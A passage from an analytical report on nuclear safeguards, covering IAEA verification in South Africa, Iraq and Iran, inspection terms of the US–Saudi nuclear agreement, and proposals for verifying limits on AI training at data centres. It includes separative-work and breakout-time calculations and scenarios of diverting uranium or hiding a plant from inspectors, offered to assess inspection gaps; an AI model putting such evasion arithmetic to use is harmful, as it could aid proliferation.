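Of the 182 states with a comprehensive agreement, 138 also had the protocol and 44 did not. The third row covers 32 of those 44. The other 12 are the 11 states with the outdated exemption and, evidently, Iran. The earlier count of 144 protocols also includes India and the five nuclear-weapon states.

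The IAEA has not finished its work on the 63 states without the broader conclusion, which can take years, so lacking the conclusion is not a sign of guilt. The number of states with it has grown slowly, from 74 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, to 75 in 2024, when Morocco received it for the first time, according to the IAEA. The total did not rise in 2025.

Nobody has publicly shown that a state ran a weapons programme while it held a broader conclusion. That is mildly reassuring, but most states with a broader conclusion probably had no programme to find, so the agency would have a good record with them even if its methods were poor.

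### Whether an ordinary agreement covers undeclared material

For the 44 states without a protocol, it matters what a comprehensive agreement obliges the IAEA to check. The board's view is that the agency must check whether a state's declaration is complete. Defenders of this view cite the second paragraph of the model text, which gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The paragraph does not limit this duty to material the state has listed. Special inspections would also make little sense if inspectors could look only at what a state had chosen to show them.

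Iran has disputed this reading, and so has Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law. The same paragraph limits the purpose of safeguards to verifying that material is not diverted to weapons, and most of the agreement is about accounting. It calls for a technical conclusion that states the amount of material unaccounted for in each part of a plant over a given period. Opponents also ask why governments would have spent years negotiating a voluntary protocol if the agency already had the authority it needed. They add that a board of 35 governments cannot enlarge other countries' treaty obligations through its decisions.

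The argument about the protocol is mistaken because authority is different from means. A tax office can have a duty to look for unreported income without a right to enter people's homes, and a later law granting that right does not show that the duty was missing before. The point about the technical conclusion is stronger, because it shows that the negotiators expected inspectors to spend most of their time on accounts. But the conclusion is one product of the work and does not override the paragraph that sets the purpose. The agency also checked whether declarations were complete in South Africa and North Korea years before the protocol existed.

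Winning this argument gives the IAEA grounds to ask questions and demand a special inspection, but it does not provide evidence. The agency acknowledges this in its annual figures, where its conclusion about the 32 states covers only declared material.

### Judging the state as a whole

Governments have also argued about how the agency should divide its effort. Inspectors once worked from standard criteria for each type of facility, so they spent their time where there was the most declared material. A large share of that time went to Canada, Germany and Japan, although few people suspected them of building weapons. Under the IAEA's state-level concept, analysts use acquisition path analysis to set objectives for the whole country. The agency can then do less at one plant and more elsewhere.

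From 2012 Russia led a campaign against this, and Argentina, Brazil and Iran were among the states that shared some of its concerns. The critics mainly feared that if officials in Vienna could decide how much inspection each state needed, they might discriminate, going easy on friends of the United States and being stricter with its opponents. They also distrusted intelligence supplied by interested governments, and complained that the secretariat had changed the system without asking the board.

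The secretariat answered in papers of 2013 and 2014, which the agency was still citing in a report to its general conference, IAEA (2025). It said that the concept gave inspectors no new legal rights and that checking declared material would remain central. It also listed the factors it would use to tell states apart:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the state's fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
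- the competence of its national accounting system;
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as unannounced inspections;
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation;
- the agency's past experience in the state.

The case for directing inspection effort by state is strong. An agency spends its time badly if it counts fuel in Canada because there is a lot of it, while a country with little fuel imports rotor steel. But critics are right that judging a state's cooperation is partly a matter of opinion. A government that contests every request on legal grounds may be hiding something, or may only be insisting on its legal rights. The evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency treats similar states alike. Publishing more of the reasoning would help them check, but it would also show a state which routes inspectors were watching least.

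### Rebuilding South Africa's production history

IAEA inspectors visited South Africa's American-supplied research reactor, SAFARI-1, and its French-supplied power station at Koeberg. The Y-Plant, a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, produced highly enriched uranium outside safeguards from 1978 until it closed in 1990. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty to report the plant.

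South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force that September. The IAEA's general conference asked the agency to verify that the country's first declaration was complete. South Africa had by then taken apart six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh, and melted down their uranium. It declared the uranium but did not disclose the bombs until President F. W. de Klerk announced them in March 1993. For a year and a half, inspectors were checking metal from nuclear weapons without being told what it had been. The declaration could be complete about nuclear material, as the agreement required, without revealing that some of it had come from bombs.

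To find out whether South Africa had kept any uranium back, inspectors had to work out how much the Y-Plant had ever made. They used the fact that an enrichment plant sorts uranium-235 but cannot create or destroy it. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in them, then

F·x(feed) = P·x(product) + W·x(waste) + losses and material still in the plant

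South Africa handed over the plant's accounting and operating records, and inspectors used them to recalculate this balance over the plant's working life. They also checked whether the plant could have made more than the state declared in the time it ran. The plant had often run badly, and in 1979 a chemical reaction spoiled the gas inside it and stopped production for months. An estimate based on its design capacity would therefore have been much too high, as early estimates for Iraq's calutrons were.

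The first calculations left an apparent discrepancy. Much of the uncertainty came from the waste, which the operators had less reason to measure carefully than the product. Suppose a plant has produced 400 tonnes of waste, and its operators believe that 0.46% of it is uranium-235 when the true figure is 0.45%. That error amounts to 40 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. Better measurements of the waste can reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because some uranium also stays in pipes and filters.

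In 1993 the agency reported that the balance was consistent with South Africa's declaration, given the normal uncertainties in such data, and that it had found no sign of anything missing. Inspectors could be confident that South Africa had not hidden most of its production, but a historical balance of this kind cannot rule out the loss of enough uranium for one bomb.

The inspectors' confidence that South Africa was hiding nothing rested heavily on its government's behaviour. De Klerk's officials offered access to any place at any time, within reason, including places with no declared material. They let inspectors question people who had worked on the weapons and trace the records of uranium going in and out of each device. Inspectors also visited the two test shafts in the Kalahari desert and watched workers make them unusable. The government could have forged some of the evidence, but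 it would have had to make years of logs agree with each other, with the waste in the yard and with the memories of many employees. Some of those employees might have talked after the change of government in 1994.

South Africa was not completely open. Before the inspectors arrived, it had destroyed the weapon designs and many other papers, saying it wanted to keep them from spreading, so the weapons were less well documented than the uranium. The IAEA did not draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, until around 2010, about eight years after South Africa's Additional Protocol came into force. No evidence of a hidden stock has appeared since.

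North Korea's 1992 declaration covered a much smaller programme and should have been easier to check, but the government would not open its waste sites. The size of a past programme seems to have mattered less than whether the government wanted inspectors to succeed.

### Iraq in 2002–03

Inspectors can also be right and fail to convince the governments that doubt them. They left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States and Britain were arguing that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. A new Security Council resolution, 1441, gave the inspectors immediate access to any site and the right to interview people in private. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, including 21 never inspected before. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of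 a revival.

The most important physical evidence against Iraq was its attempt to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Export rules restrict tubes of that width in alloys with a strength of 460 megapascals or more. By the earlier rotor-speed formula, such an alloy can withstand about 400 metres a second, so the metal alone could not rule out a centrifuge. But the walls were thick for a rotor, and specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted the CIA's explanation. The inspectors found that Iraq had been making 81-millimetre rockets from the same alloy for years. They examined the rocket factory, the design records and the stock of older tubes, and could explain the tight specifications by Iraq's trouble getting the rockets to work. They had already shown that the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries.

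On 16 March the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong", and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. The invasion began four days later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war and that its ability to restart one had steadily declined.

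Some of the disbelief was reasonable. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and was still answering questions slowly and incompletely. Somebody who was 80% sure that Iraq had restarted its programme, and who gave the inspectors a 70% chance of exposing it, should still have been about 55% sure after a clean result, according to the formula used at the start for clean inspections. Somebody who began at 10% and gave the inspectors the same chance should have ended near 3%. The inspections should have lowered both estimates, but they could not bring the two people to agree.

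Cheney's appeal to the agency's record was weaker, because the failure of the earlier inspections was little evidence that the later ones would fail. Before 1991, inspectors visited a small part of Tuwaitha twice a year. In 2003 they had nearly a decade of earlier disarmament work to compare their findings with, could arrive anywhere unannounced, and were looking for the large workshops and power supplies that a revived programme would have needed.

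The inspectors in Iraq did not find everything. In June 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, revealed that he had kept centrifuge parts and drawings buried in his garden since 1991. Iraq's declaration was therefore incomplete, but the conclusion that it had no active programme was correct. A box of drawings is far easier to hide than a working plant, so a search can give good assurance that there is no plant but almost none that there are no drawings. The success in Iraq also depended on powers well beyond those of the Additional Protocol, so an ordinary broader conclusion should not be considered as reliable.

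### How Iran's assurance ran out

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 until 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). After that, inspectors still measured the uranium at its enrichment plants but no longer had access to the workshops that made centrifuges. Cameras kept recording in the workshops, with Iran holding the footage, until Iran had them removed in June 2022. From then on, the IAEA could count the centrifuges installed at declared plants but did not know how many others Iran had built.

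Older questions also remained unresolved. In June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations that had been part of a nuclear programme it ran until the early 2000s. He could not say whether that material was still outside safeguards. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance over these matters.

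Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a text of Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes how inspectors then lost access. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

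Inspectors returned to many of the facilities that had not been bombed, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). They did not get into the damaged ones, and a second war that began on 28 February 2026 reduced their access further. They visited the Bushehr power station in early June 2026 and again in September, but no other facility in that time, according to Gulf News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

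The missing material consists mainly of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi wrote in November that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record of where material is) for the highly enriched stock more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. The agency's guidelines say they should check such material monthly, so by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

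Failing to rule out diversion is not the same as finding it, and the uranium may still be lying in tunnels under rubble. But the longer it goes unchecked, the less reliable the last count becomes. If there were a 1% chance each month that Iran moved some of the stock to a secret plant, the chance that it had done so would be 16% after 17 months. At 3% a month, it would be 40%. These rates are invented, and reasonable people could choose very different ones because the old measurements are now weak evidence of where the uranium is.

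The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities, and most of the enrichment work is already done. Making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium from it takes about 56 SWU by the formula used earlier, with waste at 20%, compared with about 4,800 SWU from natural uranium. A hundred centrifuges doing 5 SWU a year each could finish in about six weeks, but would need more than nine years if they started from natural uranium. They would fit in a small workshop, and since 2021 nobody outside Iran has had a full count of the centrifuges it has made.

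Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that diplomats suspect it is in the tunnel complex there, but its exact location and condition remain unconfirmed.

The visits to Bushehr do not help fill these gaps. The reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and inspectors can confirm that the fuel is there. Iran's foreign ministry has cited the inspections as proof that cooperation continues, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Reports IAEA Inspection at Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant*. That cooperation is real, but it covers only the reactor's own fuel.

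On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says a finding of non-compliance over the refused access came in June 2026, a year after the finding about undeclared material. It says Council action is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Eight days after the board's vote, they vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Russia and China say UN sanctions on Iran ended in October 2025, while Britain, France and the United States say the sanctions are back in force. The Council's sanctions committee has no chair and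 cannot work.

Iran argues that it cannot give safe access to bombed buildings and need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The safety problem is real, and so is the suspicion that inspection reports help somebody choose targets. Iran also said that a US offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi replied that they would try to protect confidential information. These objections do not explain why Iran has not sent the agency an updated account of its uranium, which it could do without anyone entering a damaged tunnel.

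Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors. If they found all the uranium enriched to 60% in sealed containers, they could weigh and measure it and recover most of the assurance they had in June 2025. If they found only nine-tenths of it and Iran said the rest was lost in the rubble, the missing 44 kilograms would be enough for a bomb. Centrifuges would be harder to account for, because measuring the machines Iran chose to show could not reveal how many it had made. To find that out, inspectors would need the workshops' production records, data on raw material deliveries to compare them with, and staff who were free to talk.

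## What would inspections under the US–Saudi nuclear agreement cover?

The extra inspections under the US–Saudi nuclear agreement would cover only sites where Saudi Arabia does nuclear work with American help. If Saudi Arabia built an enrichment plant elsewhere with another country's help, its ordinary safeguards agreement would require it to declare the plant, but inspectors would have few ways to find an undeclared one.

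There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has a nuclear weapons programme. Even the Arms Control Association, which strongly objects to the agreement, acknowledges that nothing shows the kingdom has done illicit nuclear work. Press reports have described an ore-processing plant built with Chinese help, which Saudi Arabia denies, and an undeclared site near al-Uyaynah, on which it has declined to comment. In *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, the former US official Richard Nephew (2026) calls such questions unsubstantiated.

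The main worry is what Saudi Arabia might do later. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed one. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* cites a September 2026 US intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons, an option a government can keep open without having a weapons programme.

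### From signature to the first inspection

The two countries' energy ministers, Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed the agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. It is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one before any major nuclear export. It had not entered into force by 4 December. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026), it will take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress pass a resolution to stop it, which Trump could veto.

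Inspectors would not go to any new site as soon as the agreement entered into force. A 123 agreement authorises trade but does not guarantee it (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and exports need separate licences. The IAEA's board must also approve the accompanying safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work begins. Trump has added the condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, and so recognise Israel, but this is not in the 123 agreement's text.

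Saudi Arabia currently has little to inspect. An Argentine company has built a research reactor there, but the reactor has no fuel yet. The government plans two 1.4-gigawatt power reactors near the Qatari border and has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

### Two agreements and a missing protocol

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exemption for states with very little nuclear material suspended most of the inspection rules until Saudi Arabia gave it up in 2024. The Arms Control Association mistakenly gives that year as the date of the agreement itself. Inspectors now have the same rights in Saudi Arabia as in any other country with an ordinary agreement.

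Under the new bilateral safeguards agreement between Washington and Riyadh, the IAEA would carry out additional inspections at "covered sites". All uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement, along with related research, must take place at a covered site. That clause does not mention power reactors, so a stand-alone American reactor might not count as one. The Arms Control Association, however, reads the agreement as covering every facility where the two countries cooperate. Whether a reactor is covered makes only a modest difference, because the comprehensive safeguards agreement already covers its fuel.

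Saudi Arabia would have to give the IAEA:

- a list of covered sites, and the use and contents of each building where joint work takes place;
- a description of fuel-cycle research at those sites;
- the scale of any manufacture of nuclear equipment related to the cooperation;
- its nuclear imports from the United States, with their locations, and its exports of covered material;
- a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities.

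It has 180 days to supply this information and must update it every year. Inspectors could enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. The IAEA would decide how often to visit, but would have to keep visits to the minimum that the agreement's purpose requires.

Inspectors may use this access to check the "correctness and completeness" of what Saudi Arabia has told them. This check is narrower than the search for undeclared activities described earlier, because the information mostly concerns covered sites. If a visit does not settle a question, the two governments must immediately consult the IAEA on how to resolve it, but they do not promise to open any other building.

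The Additional Protocol would apply to the whole country, but Saudi Arabia has not signed one. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that the bilateral provisions are "similar to aspects of" the protocol, with details still to come in implementing arrangements. On the terms published so far, inspectors' rights would differ sharply from place to place:

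| Place | Comprehensive agreement | Bilateral agreement | Additional Protocol, if Saudi Arabia had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant built with American help | Uranium accounts, routine inspection | Short-notice access across the site | Much the same |
| Reactor bought from another country | Fuel accounts, routine inspection | Apparently nothing | Short-notice access across the site |
| Uranium mine run by Saudi Arabia alone | Very little | Apparently nothing | Output figures, access |
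| Centrifuge workshop elsewhere, with no uranium | Nothing routine | Apparently nothing | Declaration, access to resolve a question |
| Secret enrichment plant | Duty to declare it, special inspection | Consultation | Access to resolve a question |

Without a protocol, Saudi Arabia also could not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, even if every covered site gave perfect results.

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's neighbour, accepted much stricter terms in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It gave up both enrichment and reprocessing (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the agreement included the Additional Protocol. Menton finds a commitment to give up both technologies in only two of the 26 American 123 agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan. Going without the protocol is also rare. By her account, the only partners without one besides Saudi Arabia are Argentina and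 Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system.

The Emirates may now want to reopen their agreement. In an attached minute, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), the United States promises them terms "no less favorable" than those of other countries in the Middle East. If the Emirates asked for the Saudi terms, the United States could end up negotiating over enrichment in a country that had already renounced it.

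### The limit on enrichment

Commentators give the agreement's enrichment limit as either 5% or 20%, and both figures are in the text. American-supplied uranium, or uranium produced with American equipment, may be enriched only if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit is then 5%, which the governments can raise to 20% after a second joint study of that level. Neither approval is automatic, so Trump's statement that there "will be no enrichment" is true for now, but the agreement does not ban enrichment permanently.

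The difference between the limits matters if somebody later takes the uranium to a hidden plant. The formula used earlier for separative work gives these figures for 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time in a 5,000 SWU-a-year plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 5,500 kg | about 4,800 SWU | nearly a year |
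| Enriched to 5% | about 480 kg | about 1,400 SWU | just over three months |
| Enriched to 20% | about 110 kg | about 460 SWU | about five weeks |

Nephew (2026) argues in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* that a verified 5% limit would keep Saudi Arabia "a reasonable distance" from weapons material. A 5% limit would be safer than a 20% one, but uranium enriched to 5% has already had about 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of the plant. Two 1.4-gigawatt reactors would use very roughly 50 tonnes of 5% fuel a year, which would take about 360,000 separative work units (SWU) to make. A plant of that size does as much enrichment work in five days as one bomb requires, although its operators would first have to rearrange the centrifuges or pass the uranium through them several times.

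The joint study may well reject enrichment. Wright has said there is no reason to bring it to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because the country has no reactor yet, and most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium. The study must also consider proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards. Nephew welcomes the inclusion of uranium conversion, because a large conversion plant could also supply gas to secret centrifuges.

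### A plant closed to its hosts

If the study supports enrichment, the plant would probably be what press reports call a "black box", which Saudi staff could not open. The legal basis is the agreement's ban on transferring restricted data, a category in American law that includes information on producing enriched uranium. Nephew concludes that no American company could legally tell the Saudis how the process works. Jennifer Gordon, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, says American companies would run the site.

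The ban is a real barrier, but the agreement also provides for later talks on transferring "sensitive nuclear technologies" and the approvals such transfers would need. The two provisions are compatible if the machines arrive sealed and the designs stay in the United States. The Arms Control Association says knowledge could still leak because the joint study will discuss the technology, the Saudi nuclear regulator may want safety information, and Saudi Arabia must describe the plant to the IAEA.

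That last duty would be awkward to fulfill because the government responsible for the declaration would not fully know what was inside its own plant. Inspectors could work around this by measuring the uranium entering and leaving the sealed area, as they can at Resende, where Brazil keeps its machines partly covered. They would also need enough access, perhaps with American help, to check that no pipe bypassed the measuring points.

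A closed plant might make a secret one easier to notice. If Americans bring and maintain all the machines, Saudi companies have no obvious reason to buy rotor steel or centrifuge bearings, so such a purchase would be more suspicious than in a country with its own centrifuge industry. But the plant would also give Saudi Arabia an innocent explanation for some enriched dust. If the legal plant makes 4% fuel, 4% particles on a technician's overalls would be much weaker evidence of a secret one.

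Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant, expelling the Americans and taking over the machines even if it didn't understand them well enough to copy them. Inspectors would know immediately that something was wrong, but unless the departing staff disabled it, a plant with a capacity of 360,000 SWU a year would leave other governments very little time to respond.

### Diversion from a covered site

Suppose Saudi Arabia has such a plant and someone there secretly removes 480 kilograms of 5% uranium, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Inspectors would probably detect the theft through the ordinary accounts kept under the comprehensive agreement. If the plant makes 50 tonnes a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 0.2%, the balance is uncertain by about 100 kilograms, and a loss nearly five times as large should be noticeable.

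An annual balance might come too late, since a hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could finish the work in just over three months. The bilateral agreement helps because inspectors could arrive on a day's notice between balances, or ask to see a neighbouring building within two hours. If the operators used the inspected plant to enrich above 5%, environmental samples could reveal it. The theft would also succeed only if American staff missed it or took part in it.

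Inspections would be weakest at detecting undeclared uranium. Operators might feed undeclared natural uranium through the plant at night and remove the product before morning, much as Richter imagined undeclared targets in the Osirak reactor. Samples of the product would look normal because it would be enriched to the usual level. The main protections would be unannounced visits, tamper-proof flow meters and the American staff. Comparing the country's ore production with the amount declared at the plant would help, but the Arms Control Association thinks the agreement would not cover mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does alone, and might not reveal what the country has done in the past.

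A joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine, according to the Arms Control Association. That is a good argument against enriching Saudi ore for reactors, which would need about 570 tonnes of natural uranium a year in this example. Mining costs would matter much less for a weapons programme, which could make its first bomb from about 5.5 tonnes and would not need to compete with the market price.

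### A plant built with another partner's help

Suppose instead that Saudi Arabia builds a small centrifuge plant hundreds of kilometres from any covered site, with machines from another country and uranium from its own mine. The bilateral agreement gives inspectors no way to find it, because the plant is not part of the cooperation with America and so is not a covered site. The ten-year plan might mention it, but only if the government were honest.

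Inspecting the covered sites could still help by accident, for example if inspectors found a stray particle they couldn't explain. The consultation clause would then bring in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia and the IAEA. But few Saudis would work inside a closed, American-run plant, so it would be fairly easy to keep the two programmes apart.

The comprehensive agreement is more useful here than the new one because it would make the secret plant a breach and let the IAEA ask for a special inspection if the agency had good enough information. That information would have to come from outside the covered sites. Saudi export controls are unlikely to help much. According to the US government's proliferation assessment, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the kingdom lacks comprehensive ones.

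If an Additional Protocol were in force, the IAEA could respond to a suspicious satellite image by formally requesting access, and inspectors could be at the plant's gate within about a day. Saudi Arabia could still delay or refuse, but a refusal would be evidence. Without the protocol, the IAEA would have to start with a special inspection, which is rarely used.

Saudi Arabia's partner need not be secret. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study rejects an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment on its own or with another supplier after ten years. Nephew found the official text better than such press accounts suggested, but two side letters remain confidential and may contain the missing terms. The Arms Control Association presumes that a plant built without the United States would fall outside the bilateral safeguards agreement. If so, inspectors would count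 uranium at the declared plant under the comprehensive agreement, but would have no extra right to look for the workshops that made its centrifuges.

### Whether partial inspection is good enough

The Trump administration presents the agreement as a commercial opportunity and a nonproliferation success. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". Supporters also argue that if the United States does not supply Saudi Arabia, the kingdom will buy from China or Russia, which demand fewer assurances. This argument is persuasive for reactors, since Chinese and Russian companies have been invited to bid. It is weaker for enrichment, because neither country has supplied the kingdom with the technology and both are also subject to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions.

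Nephew was more critical in July, before the text was published, but now defends the agreement with reservations. His strongest argument here is that it favours American suppliers so heavily that Washington would have something close to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. If the whole programme depended on American consent, the covered sites would include nearly all its sensitive work. This dependence could deter an open deal with another supplier, because Saudi Arabia would risk losing fuel and support for its reactors. But it would not reveal a secret deal, and Nephew lists the risk of Saudi cheating among the remaining problems. The definition of "qualified suppliers" also allows foreign companies if both governments agree.

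The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection provisions "very satisfactory" in November, as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. He had earlier spoken of "added layers of very stringent verification". That is a reasonable description of the covered sites, compared with an ordinary agreement alone, but the provisions add almost nothing in the rest of the country.

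The administration's assessment says the bilateral agreement gives added confidence against the "possible diversion of material", but doesn't make the same claim about secret plants. Some of the agreement's supporters claim much more. Senator John Cornyn, quoted in WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, said that with IAEA monitoring "we would know if there were anything different going on". Iraq's record at Tuwaitha is a good reason to doubt this.

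The Arms Control Association objects that the United States gave up the protocol in the kind of case it was designed for, a country whose leaders have said they might seek a bomb. It also fears that other governments will ask for the same terms. The administration could answer that Saudi Arabia had refused the protocol for more than a decade, so the realistic alternative was no agreement. But without an agreement, the United States would not be offering help with enrichment. The agreement is better than ordinary safeguards at detecting diversion, but an American-backed enrichment plant would increase the amount of material worth diverting.

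The title of Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) suggests a middle course between accepting the agreement as written and rejecting it. The Arms Control Association notes that Congress could approve the agreement on condition that Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol, or attach that condition to exports in a separate law. Congress did something similar with China when it made export licences depend on certified nonproliferation commitments. It could pass such a law after the agreement takes effect. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the new Congress should be able to make implementation difficult, though a new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

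## What would inspecting declared data centres establish, and what would it miss?

Inspecting declared data centres could establish how many AI chips they hold and give fairly good evidence of whether those chips are training a large model. It would reveal very little about undeclared chips, so an agreement to limit AI training would have the same gap as inspections of the covered sites in Saudi Arabia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that international proposals for such limits were still concepts or in early negotiation. Nobody has yet inspected a data centre under such an agreement, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests, simulations and export controls.

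### What an agreement might forbid

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, one chip would need almost 800 years for a training run of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 chips would need about a month. The chips have to exchange results after almost every adjustment, so developers normally put them close together and connect them with fast cables. An agreement might forbid training runs above a set number of operations but allow inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or do other work.

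*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 operations as an example of a first ceiling. That would be strict, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). An agreement could also limit processing speed, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out. Inspectors could check a speed limit more easily, because they could work out a cluster's speed from the number and type of its chips. But such a limit would also restrict parties that only wanted to run inference.

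### Counts, records and chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This is close to what the IAEA does with fuel assemblies, and the IAEA's sampling formula works here too. If an operator had replaced 1,000 of 100,000 chips with dummies, inspectors who tested 230 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. The 1,000 missing chips would take more than nine months to complete a run of 10^25 operations.

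A correct count does not show what the chips are doing. To check their use, the operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could work out whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips and its records account for 90% of their time. The remaining 10% comes to 60,000 chip-days a month. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so one month of unexplained time is too little, but five months would be enough.

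The records could be false. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call this "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another check, in which inspectors' equipment would record a short digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so the inspectors would not need to keep the data itself. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched the fingerprints.

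Chips could also measure their own use. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains counters for its operations, but they were designed to find faults and an operator could tamper with them. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take about four more years to reach enough data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, discuss chips with a separate monitoring processor inside a tamper-proof case. Rival governments would have to agree on its design and watch the factories, and chips already in use would still need other checks.

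### Finding training in the power supply

A power meter is attractive because inspectors can own it and keep the operator away from it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training at a data centre that had declared only inference as its main work.

In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no steady rhythm, because users' requests come and go. The researchers wrote software that looks for a rhythm near one cycle a second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. These changes occur in real runs when, for example, a chip overheats.

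Operators treat measurements of whole facilities as trade secrets, so the researchers simulated them. They generated 200 five-minute measurements with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets also included eight smaller training jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak power. With the alarm set to go off falsely in 1% of measurements, the software detected at least 96% of the large training runs. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second.

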